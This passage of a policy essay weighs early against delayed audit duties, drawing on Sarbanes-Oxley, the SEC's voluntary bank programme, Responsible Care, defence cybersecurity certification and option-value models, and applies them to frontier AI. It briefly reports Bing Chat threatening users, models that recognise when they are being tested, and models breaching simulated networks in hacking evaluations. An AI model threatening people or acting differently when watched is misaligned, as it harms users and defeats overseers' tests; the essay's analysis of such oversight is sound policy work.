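The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is an older example, and enough years have passed to show what happened after a bad start. The US Congress passed it in 2002, following the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to report each year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. One such control is a rule that two people must approve a large payment. The company's outside auditor must also examine the controls and give an opinion on them.

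When the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required audits of companies' internal controls over financial reporting, accounting firms existed to do them but had no settled method. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors, and the Board's first standard for this work received final approval only in June 2004. The requirement applied to larger companies with financial years ending from mid-November 2004. Many auditors tested far more controls than they needed to, because they had little guidance on what they could leave out and a new supervisor was about to inspect their work.

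The costs were much higher than officials had expected. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, predicted an average of $91,000 a year for each company, excluding the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies about the first year and found an average of $4.36 million, including about $1.3 million for the auditor. Even without that fee, the companies spent more than thirty times the SEC's estimate, although the figures are not directly comparable because the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of $5 billion.

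The oversight board replaced its standard in 2007. Under the new one, auditors start with the accounts where a serious error is most likely and spend less time on minor controls. They also no longer have to evaluate how managers reached their own conclusion. An SEC survey published in 2009 found that the average cost of compliance had fallen 19%, from $2.87 million before the reforms to $2.33 million after them. Some of that saving probably came from experience, since companies no longer had to document their controls from scratch.

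Researchers later found benefits as well. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues reported in 2009 that investors demanded a higher return from companies with weak controls. When an auditor confirmed a change in a company's controls, its cost of raising money from shareholders changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that investors believed the auditors, which is much of the purpose of an audit. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that companies exempt from the auditor's check generally had to correct their published accounts more often than those subject to it, though the exempt companies are smaller and might have made more mistakes anyway.

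Those exemptions also show that a postponed duty can end up being dropped. The SEC delayed the auditor's check for the smallest listed companies several times because of the cost, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. The exemption may well have been justified, but the SEC had presented each delay as extra time to prepare.

A later start might have saved some money in the first year, particularly if auditors had been given the standard a year earlier, but the board probably would not have written a better standard in the meantime. The standard's main fault was that it led auditors to test too much, and the board had little evidence of this until thousands of companies had been audited and complained about the bill. A trial with a few dozen companies might have revealed the problem more cheaply.

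### When an early duty builds the missing capacity

An early duty did build capacity in some of these cases. The number of notified bodies approved under the device regulation almost tripled between 2020 and 2026. But 45 of the 51 bodies with approval in October 2025 had already certified devices under the old rules, so the duty raised the standard of an existing trade, which is easier than creating one. Section 404 similarly turned financial auditors into auditors of controls within about three years, at high cost.

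New York's audit requirement created much less demand. Most employers that could judge for themselves whether they needed an audit decided they didn't. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, the city's employers published only nineteen audits in the first six months, which is too little work to support many auditors.

The platform audits had guaranteed buyers, and large accounting firms took the work at once. But this demand did not produce expertise in algorithms, because an auditor could decline to give an opinion on them and still deliver a report. In the medical and financial cases, somebody could reject poor work. In medicine, a national authority can refuse to approve a weak notified body. In finance, the oversight board inspects auditors, and it could rewrite its own standard when the standard proved too costly.

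Illinois will require developers to hire auditors from 2028 but will have no body to inspect those auditors. On this evidence, its first audits are likely to resemble those of the large platforms. The reports will probably arrive on time, many of them from accounting firms, and rely on the developers' own definitions wherever the law is unclear. Those definitions are proper criteria for checking a promise in a developer's own framework, but poor ones for checking a duty that the legislature wrote, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 72 hours, because the developer could then decide what counts as an incident.

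Illinois could reduce this risk before the first audit begins, without waiting for the science of AI safety to be finished. The NYU Stern Center wants the state's emergency management agency to issue guidance. That guidance could ask auditors to state whose definition they used for each duty, to list every duty on which they gave no opinion, and not to skip a duty merely because the attorney general is investigating it.

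How long the repairs took is a greater worry. The oversight board took three years to replace its standard, and the EU took roughly five to overcome the shortage of notified bodies. Hip replacements and company accounts change slowly enough to make such delays tolerable. A frontier developer would probably release several generations of models in that time, so a faulty audit standard for AI could do most of its harm before anyone corrected it.

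## Cases where outside checks came too late

Waiting for better auditors and criteria is risky too, because harm may happen before audits begin. American investment banks before the 2008 financial crisis, chemical companies in the 1990s and US defence contractors since 2017 all made voluntary promises or assessed their own compliance. Regulators and the chemical industry turned to stronger checks only after something had gone wrong.

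Earlier audits could plausibly have prevented the harm in the case of the defence contractors, but this is doubtful for the chemical companies. They probably would not have prevented it in the case of the banks, whose supervisors noticed many of the problems in time and did little about them. Like the cases of premature audits, these cases are skewed towards schemes that failed.

### The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks

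Before 2004, the SEC regulated the parts of an investment bank that traded securities for customers, but not the parent company or its other subsidiaries. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, said in May 2008 that no law required the parent to measure its capital or keep enough ready money for the whole group. The SEC tried to fill this gap in 2004 with a voluntary programme called Consolidated Supervised Entities. The five largest investment banks, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, all joined.

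The banks had strong reasons to volunteer. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) explains that those that joined could use a more favourable method of calculating their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. The EU was also about to restrict the European business of American banks that had no US regulator supervising the whole group. In return, each bank agreed to let the SEC inspect its parent company, to keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and to hold enough ready money to survive a year without new unsecured loans.

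According to its own figures, Bear Stearns met the capital requirements throughout its time in the programme, including the week it collapsed. That week, in March 2008, rumours spread that it was short of money, and its lenders stopped renewing their loans. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency funding on Friday 14 March, and by Sunday JP Morgan had agreed to buy the bank.

The SEC's staff had known about many of the bank's weaknesses:

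| What SEC staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|
| Bear Stearns' holdings of mortgage securities had grown for years and exceeded its own internal limits | Made no effort to limit them |
| Its borrowing was high compared with its capital | Made no effort to have it reduced |
| Its risk managers were understaffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages and worked too closely with traders | Missed chances to press the bank to fix this |
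| Two hedge funds it managed collapsed in June 2007, raising questions about how senior managers handled a crisis | Did not reassess the bank's plan for communicating in a crisis |

The capital rule made the high borrowing look safer than it was. Bear Stearns' assets were worth about 33 times its capital, so a fall of roughly 3% in their value would have wiped the capital out. But the rule counted assets classed as safe at only part of their value. If it had counted $33 of assets as $8, for example, a bank with $1 of capital would have had a capital ratio of 12.5% and passed comfortably.

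The liquidity test wrongly assumed that a bank in a crisis could still borrow against good collateral, perhaps on worse terms, even if it lost its unsecured loans. Bear Stearns had $21 billion in liquid funds in early March, far above the required $5 billion, but its lenders then refused even good collateral.

A compliance auditor would therefore have passed Bear Stearns. An adequacy assessment might have found the weakness, but only if the assessor had imagined a kind of panic that, according to the SEC, no regulatory model for banks had considered, including the international standards for commercial banks. Making the programme compulsory earlier would not have corrected that omission.

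The programme's rules required external auditors to review the banks' risk management systems, but the SEC's staff let the banks' internal auditors do it instead. The staff had no authority to allow this. An external auditor might have described the shortage of risk managers in a signed report, which would have been harder to ignore. But the staff already knew about the shortage, so the report would mainly have added pressure.

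It is less clear whether the staff lacked power or the will to use it. A finance professor who advised the SEC Office of Inspector General found no sign that the staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. They acted as though they had no mandate to do so while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10%. Only about 25 people ran the whole programme. The Inspector General did not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse, and better supervision might not have prevented it.

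By late September 2008, the programme had no banks left to supervise. Lehman Brothers had announced its bankruptcy, Bank of America was buying Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had won approval to become bank holding companies, which are subject to mandatory supervision by the Federal Reserve. SEC Chairman Cox ended the programme on 26 September. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the crisis had made it abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the SEC's mandate.

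Cox was partly right to blame the programme's voluntary basis, and he had already asked Congress for a compulsory programme with the power to make a struggling bank sell parts of its business. But he also had an interest in blaming it, because the Inspector General had just criticised his staff. A bank that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and risked restrictions in Europe, so the threat to leave was weaker than Cox implied. The staff could have tested that threat by demanding that Bear Stearns reduce its mortgage holdings.

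### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. By 1990, 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% in 1980. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 to improve its members' safety and environmental performance, and thereby the public's opinion of them.

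Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes did not specify how much pollution companies had to cut. One code, for instance, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company choose the amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

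Members graded their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on each other.

King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used data on emissions of 246 toxic chemicals that 3,606 American chemical plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit, so that a company would not rate worse simply for running large plants or working in a dirty part of the industry.

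In 1990, companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. So were larger companies, those that concentrated on chemicals, and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Measured against similar plants, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence about who joined. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. They caution against claiming that membership made companies worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study fairly consistently shows no visible advantage from the programme, even though the whole industry cut its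 toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period.

An earlier audit against the codes probably would not have changed these results much. Anyone could already look up a plant's emissions in the government's database, as King and Lenox did. The programme lacked a level of emissions that counted as failure and a penalty for companies that failed. Without these, an auditor could have passed one of the worst polluters in a sector after confirming that it had a programme for reducing waste.

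The industry later strengthened the programme. It told Duke University's student newspaper that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described compliance and auditing as mandatory under Responsible Care and considered the industry ahead of others on this.

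King believes the research contributed to the change. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he cites a federal report according to which his work with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. He also argues that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, backed by pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. Certification alone cannot provide all of this. If a company still chooses its own emissions target, certifying its management system can leave the old weakness in place.

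King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect each other. The institute twice gave its findings on a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear scheme also covered fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Even so, the scheme is a useful counterexample to Cox's statement, because it was voluntary and worked when a regulator with real power backed it.

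### Why weak performers join

A voluntary scheme can attract the companies that most need its reputation and are least willing to meet its requirements. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) divides this into two problems. Weak performers join to hide among stronger ones (adverse selection), and once they are members, they make less effort because nobody checks (moral hazard). The earlier account of companies volunteering to avoid a law explains why an industry starts such a scheme, but not why some members then do so little.

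Careful companies can lose money when careless ones join their association. Suppose a customer would pay $100 more to buy from a careful company but cannot tell which companies are careful. Being careful costs a company $60 per order. If four careful companies form an association that customers trust, each gains $40 per order. Now six careless companies sign the same promises. Only four of the ten members are careful, so the customer will pay a member only $40 extra. The careful companies now lose $20 per order, while the careless ones gain $40 because they spend nothing on being careful. A careful company can avoid the loss by becoming careless too.

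An auditor doesn't have to catch every careless member to prevent this. Suppose a careless company has a 25% chance of being exposed, and would lose $300 in business if it were. If it joined while the association still contained only careful companies, it would have a 75% chance of gaining $100 and a 25% chance of losing $300. On average it would gain nothing, so it would have no reason to join. But if exposure didn't lose it any business, joining would be worthwhile unless the auditor was certain to catch it. The SEC's supervision of Bear Stearns was close to this, since the staff found serious problems and the bank suffered no consequences for them.

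Responsible Care only partly fits the theory. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members in 1990, but they found no sign that such companies rushed to join afterwards or that cleaner ones left. Many large companies probably stayed because they had reputations to protect and benefited from any improvement in the industry's image. A voluntary scheme can therefore survive for years with both sincere and insincere members, and outsiders have little way to tell them apart.

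The AI commitments leave room for the same behaviour. All the companies that made the Seoul commitments could say they had promised a safety framework, including the six that had still not published one by March 2025. Some of these six may have been careful in private, but outsiders could not tell this from their signatures. A law such as the one in Illinois covers every large developer, so it doesn't depend on who chooses to join. Developers will still be tempted to do as little as possible, which the audit is supposed to limit.

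### Cybersecurity of US defence contractors

American defence contractors store sensitive government information on their own computers, where foreign governments can try to steal it. From the end of 2017, a clause in their contracts required them to protect this information with the 110 security controls in the NIST SP 800-171 standard. The requirement was legally binding, but contractors mostly judged their own compliance.

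Signs soon appeared that this did not work well. In 2018 the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen a large amount of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor. In 2019 the Defense Department's Inspector General found that a small group of contractors it examined did not consistently use the required protections, such as strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login.

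The department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in early 2020. The first version had five levels and would have required every contractor to pass an outside assessment. After complaints about the cost, the department reduced the levels to three and let companies with less sensitive information continue to assess themselves. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* reports that the program was largely on hold from 2022 until well into 2024 while officials finished the rules.

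The new version finally started in November 2025, with a first phase that relied on self-assessment. Outside checks were due to begin on 10 November 2026 for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this affected roughly 80,000 companies. In a third phase, government assessors would have examined the contractors with the most sensitive data.

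The department, now officially called the Department of War, suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs", which it says were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Its *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) adds that, according to the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, there were too few assessors to do all the evaluations by November. Contractors must still protect the data, and for now the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government checks.

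### Whether there were enough assessors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had warned of a possible shortage of assessors four months before the suspension. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the department had not identified all the outside factors that could obstruct the scheme or decided how to deal with them. The chief concern, according to ExecutiveGov, was whether there were enough certified assessors for about 80,000 contractors. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the Pentagon needed thousands of assessment firms, but it had 103.

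Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* instead blames the contractors, arguing that for eight months in a row, assessors could have handled more companies than were ready. Summit 7 is a vendor that benefits when contractors keep preparing, but its method allows a rough check. It assumes that two assessors complete two assessments a month and a third person reviews four, so finishing two a month takes the equivalent of 2.5 people.

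When the department suspended the phase, there were slightly over 1,000 certified assessors and 110 authorised firms, and nearly 2,000 contractors had the required certificate, according to The Cyber AB's *Statement on the Department of War's Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements*, from the body that accredits the assessors. On Summit 7's assumptions, 1,000 assessors could complete about 800 assessments a month:

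- In the four months before the deadline, they could have certified about 3,200 more companies.
- The roughly 78,000 companies without a certificate would have taken them about eight years.

Both sides have a case, because there were enough assessors for the companies asking to be assessed but far too few for all the companies that would eventually need it. The shortage on the first day would have been smaller than these figures suggest, because the requirement would have applied as new contracts came up, not to all 80,000 companies at once. But a contractor that waited for its next contract before seeking an assessment might have faced a long queue.

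The contractors' lack of readiness also casts doubt on self-assessment. Poireault cites an October 2025 survey in which only 1% of them felt fully prepared for an outside audit, though they had been required to use the same 110 controls for almost eight years. If their earlier assessments had been accurate, most would have needed little more than better records. Some probably did comply but could not prove it, since an audit requires more documentation than a self-assessment. Others had probably overrated their own compliance.

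The quality of the assessors was uncertain too. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 audit by the department's Office of Inspector General found that officials had not effectively checked whether assessment firms met all the requirements before authorising them. The office's recommendations included verifying that every authorised firm had signed its agreement and code of conduct. The scheme had a licensing process, which critics of the Illinois law want for AI auditors, but officials did not apply it carefully.

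### What an earlier defence audit could have caught

An earlier audit would have helped more with defence contractors than with Bear Stearns or the chemical companies, because the criteria already existed. An assessor can check whether employees need a second proof of identity to log in, and the Inspector General had found such failures by examining a small sample. The department could also refuse contracts to companies that failed. It is less certain that better controls would have stopped the thefts, because a well-funded foreign government can sometimes defeat a company that follows every rule.

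The department could not have audited 80,000 companies in 2018, since it didn't have enough assessors even in 2026. But it could have started with the few hundred contractors that held the most valuable information, or inspected a random sample each year. Random inspections would have let a small number of assessors influence many more companies than they could visit. In the earlier example, a one-in-four chance of getting caught was enough to discourage cheating when getting caught had serious consequences.

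The delay and the shortage of assessors made each other worse. While the scheme was on hold, contractors had little reason to pay for an assessment, and firms had little reason to train assessors for customers who might never come. Medical device manufacturers in the EU had similarly waited to apply until a deadline forced them to. The certification scheme began to attract assessors and contractors once it had firm dates, but by then there was too little time to meet those dates.

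The department has not abandoned outside checks. By September it had received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is unsurprising because many respondents were contractors that would have had to pay. Davies said the scheme should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments of a single moment. That weakness would matter even more for an AI developer that releases several models between yearly audits. In October the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

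For now, the nearly 2,000 contractors that obtained certificates have paid for something their competitors no longer need. Assessment firms that hired staff for November 2026 have probably lost much of the work they expected and will be harder to persuade to prepare for a new date.

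## Weighing the cost of acting early against the cost of waiting

The earlier cases include audits that came too early and checks that came too late, but they don't show which mistake would be worse for frontier AI. A short calculation can relate the few quantities that the answer depends on.

### A two-period comparison

Suppose a legislature can impose an audit duty now, or wait two years and decide again. Five quantities matter:

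- *H* is the harm the duty would avert during those two years, minus the cost of complying with it.
- *B* is the net benefit, after the two years, of a duty with good criteria.
- *p* is the probability that the criteria chosen now turn out to be good.
- *K* is the cost of correcting criteria that turn out to be bad.
- *s* is the probability that the legislature can still pass the duty if it waits.

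This comparison assumes for now that waiting reveals which criteria are good. A legislature that acts now gains H and later B, but also incurs K with probability 1 − p. One that waits forgoes H and gains B only if it can still pass the law.

> value of acting now = H + B − (1 − p) × K
>
> value of waiting = s × B

Acting now is therefore better when:

> H + (1 − s) × B > (1 − p) × K

The left side is the cost of waiting, which combines the harm done in the meantime with the risk of losing the law altogether. The right side is the cost of acting early.

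In this invented example, H is $20 million, B is $100 million, p is 40% and s is 80%. In the first version, the legislature writes the criteria into the statute, so correcting them takes another vote and costs $80 million. In the second, a regulator can revise them after each round of audits, at a cost of $30 million.

| | Criteria fixed in the statute | Criteria a regulator can revise |
|---|---|---|
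| Cost of correcting bad criteria (K) | $80 million | $30 million |
| Average correction cost (60% of K) | $48 million | $18 million |
| Value of acting now | $72 million | $102 million |
| Value of waiting | $80 million | $80 million |
| Better choice | Wait | Act now |

Only K differs between the columns, and the better choice between acting early and waiting changes when K is about $67 million. A legislature that doubts its criteria can therefore make them cheaper to change instead of postponing the duty. The EU did something like this when it put the details for general-purpose models in a code that the Commission can revise without reopening the AI Act.

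In the first column, acting now would be worth more than waiting if the chance of passing the law later fell below 72%, or if the legislature learned nothing during the delay. In the second case, the chance of bad criteria would still be 60% two years later, and waiting would be worth only about $42 million.

The calculation leaves out interest rates and treats every harm as a sum of money that can be averaged with others. Treating harm this way is reasonable for wasted audit fees but much less so for a catastrophe, which a legislature may want to avoid even at a cost well above the average loss.

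### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why governments seldom have good information and effective control at the same time. They can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In the calculation, p starts low and rises with experience, while s starts high and falls.

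Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car, an example that Croy (1996) discusses in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could predict the air pollution it would cause. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but cars are difficult to change because so much else depends on them. People who profit from a technology also organise to defend it, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares the dilemma with later experience.

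The article concludes that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Governments have done well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine that emits a known pollutant. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where competent organisations run standardised systems with several layers of protection. They have struggled most with newly discovered kinds of risk, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and broad, poorly defined capabilities.

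Frontier AI belongs partly in the difficult group, because its capabilities are broad and developers often discover them only after training. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they are easier to supervise than millions of drivers. Supervision will become harder if powerful models become cheap to train or more developers release model weights.

In the successes the article describes, regulators often let the harm grow and caught up later, as they did with polluting cars. According to the article, this works only if the damage builds up gradually and doesn't become irreversible before the rules are in place.

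Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without predicting the mistakes. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have budgeted for monitoring it.

The objection is weaker for AI audits because legislators can already name several of the harms they fear, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and have rough estimates of what an audit costs. They will miss some harms, but they know more than car makers did in 1908.

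### Why irreversibility can favour either side

Economists have described more exactly when it is better to wait. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. The owner can develop preserved land later but cannot undo development.

Suppose development is worth $10 million. Preservation is worth either nothing or $18 million, with equal probability, and the owner will soon learn which. Preservation is worth $9 million on average, so an owner who had to decide now would develop. An owner who waits can develop if preservation turns out to be worth nothing and preserve if it turns out to be worth $18 million, for an average of $14 million. The owner should wait if the delay costs less than $4 million in lost income.

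That $4 million is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument in 1994 about a firm that must decide whether to build a factory before it knows what its product will sell for.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that Arrow and Fisher's model has the same mathematical form as Dixit and Pindyck's. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the values they measure. Arrow and Fisher's value is what the owner gains from learning if the land stays undeveloped, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the whole net gain from postponing development. In both models, waiting has this extra value only because the decision-maker learns something.

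Irreversible harm is a reason to regulate early, and the difficulty of repealing a law is a reason to wait, but neither is always decisive. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) points out that both effects operate at once. Waiting to require a filter spares the polluter an expense it cannot recover, but it also allows pollution from which nature may not recover.

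A later paper by Pindyck, *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), gives the example of a policy that ends some pollution at a cost of $2 billion. Its benefit is $2.5 billion by a conventional analysis, which seems to justify adopting it at once. The government could also wait ten years, learn whether the pollution is more or less harmful than expected, and adopt the policy only if it is more harmful.

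| Assumption | Cost of adopting now instead of waiting | Benefit of adopting now instead of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution fades by 2% a year and the money is gone for good | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Pollution fades by only 1% a year | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| As in the first row, but the government can recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy | $0.73 billion | $0.82 billion | Act now |

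The answer is reversed in the second row because the damage lasts longer, and in the third because the policy is easy to undo. The third row resembles the earlier case in which a regulator could revise the audit criteria.

Pindyck also finds that waiting becomes more attractive if the government becomes less certain how harmful the pollution is but its average estimate stays the same. If the problem turns out to be mild, a government that waited has avoided spending money it would have regretted. Uncertainty about the dangers of AI therefore justifies acting now only if it comes with a higher estimate of the average harm or a reason to think the harm would be permanent.

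Sims notes that in research on environmental policy, two reasons to wait, sunk costs and political inflexibility, often outweigh the irreversibility of the damage, which is a reason to act early. The balance is probably different for AI audits. A developer pays for an audit each year and could stop if the legislature repealed the duty, whereas a power station can't recover the money it spent on a filter. Political inflexibility is still a reason to wait, because a legislature may find a bad audit law hard to repeal once auditors depend on it for work.

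AI can also cause irreversible damage. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall stolen or published weights. Audits of weight security should therefore come earlier than audits of, say, how clearly a developer describes its models, even if the criteria for both are equally rough.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology. In the model, the new technology improves faster than the old one and can be used in every sector, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

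A sector should switch to the new technology when:

> extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current belief that the technology will cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is one, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology afterwards. In the numerical example, the three start at 20%, 5% and 50%. Their product is a risk of only 0.5% a year, but the loss continues indefinitely.

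Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more sectors should adopt the technology. Optimal adoption is therefore gradual at first and usually speeds up later. In the example, the whole economy takes about 40 years to adopt a technology that raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years to adopt one that raises it to 3.8%.

The better technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do would exceed what it produces. Its potential damage grows faster, and its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

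In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax on use can correct this if the government knows enough about the harm in each sector. A simpler policy keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until society is more confident that it is safe. This is cruder than the ideal tax but better than no regulation.

The model supports caution in general, but it doesn't show when audits should begin. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely. They also leave out ways of preventing misuse, and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Good audits might prevent some misuse, in which case they would be a substitute for slower adoption. Acemoglu and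 Lensman also acknowledge that the probabilities are guesses.

It is also too late to regulate before AI is widely used. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by early 2026, and use continues to spread while regulators wait.

Watching for disasters is also a slow way to learn. In the example, the estimated probability that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to only about 19% after eighteen months without one, and to about 8% after twenty years. A legislature that wants to learn faster needs other evidence, such as test results or records of near misses.

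In Gans's model, by contrast, holding companies liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because courts can use information that regulators did not have. This is a good argument against broad early bans. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage that far exceeds its assets. Liability also depends on proving what the company did, and the records an audit requires would make that easier.

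### How much evidence should come first

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but is harder because AI changes faster than researchers can assess it. They don't recommend how to resolve it, because their report deliberately avoids policy advice. Others disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who want policy to wait. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, the state's first frontier AI bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In his veto message, Governor Newsom also asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm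 Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

These are reasonable demands for a law that forbids something. If a model gives a novice no more help than a search engine does, restricting the model would impose a large burden and prevent little harm. A legislature that acts on a mistaken fear may also impose a duty that doesn't address the real danger.

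Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is incomplete partly because companies control it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the behaviour but never published a report explaining what caused it. Companies may take a long time to volunteer such explanations. Rules that require disclosure would produce evidence, so refusing to pass them for lack of evidence is circular.

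They also argue that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it broke up in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Similarly, some of the harms people fear from AI would have no smaller version to observe first.

They also make a weaker argument, comparing recent calls for evidence with statements that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used to delay regulation. They point out that a prominent article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen co-authors. Readers should know about those ties. But people with an interest in delay can still be right that the evidence is thin, and some of the critics quoted have no obvious stake in the companies.

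The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. The same seventeen co-authors asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and called for incident reporting and monitoring as well. Much of the dispute disappears once a legislature separates duties that produce evidence from limits that depend on it:

| Kind of duty | How much evidence it needs first | What it adds to the evidence |
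|---|---|---|
| Report incidents and publish test results | Little | Facts that only companies now have |
| Compliance audit | Moderate, because somebody must define the terms | Which promises companies keep, and which are too vague to test |
| Fixed limit on a model's risk | A lot | Little, unless companies must also report how they measured it |

Disclosure duties are easy to correct and make better criteria more likely later, so they do well in the two-period calculation even if p is low. The case for a compliance audit is less clear. Legislators could learn from its first reports which clauses to rewrite, but only if auditors are willing to say when they could not test something.

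Disclosure may become less useful over time. Rost cites COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are hidden only because its maker treats them as a trade secret, so a disclosure rule would largely solve the problem. A frontier model that recognises when it is being tested is harder to understand, even for its developer. This is a reason to require disclosure soon, while what companies publish still reveals a good deal about their models.

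Some evidence that was missing in 2024 is now available. Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is still ambiguous. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The companies acted without proof of harm, which some opponents of regulation say governments should not do.

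### The pace of AI and the length of legal lead times

In April 2026 a model became the first to beat a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, since nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, models went from beating the easiest network to beating the hardest in about eight months.

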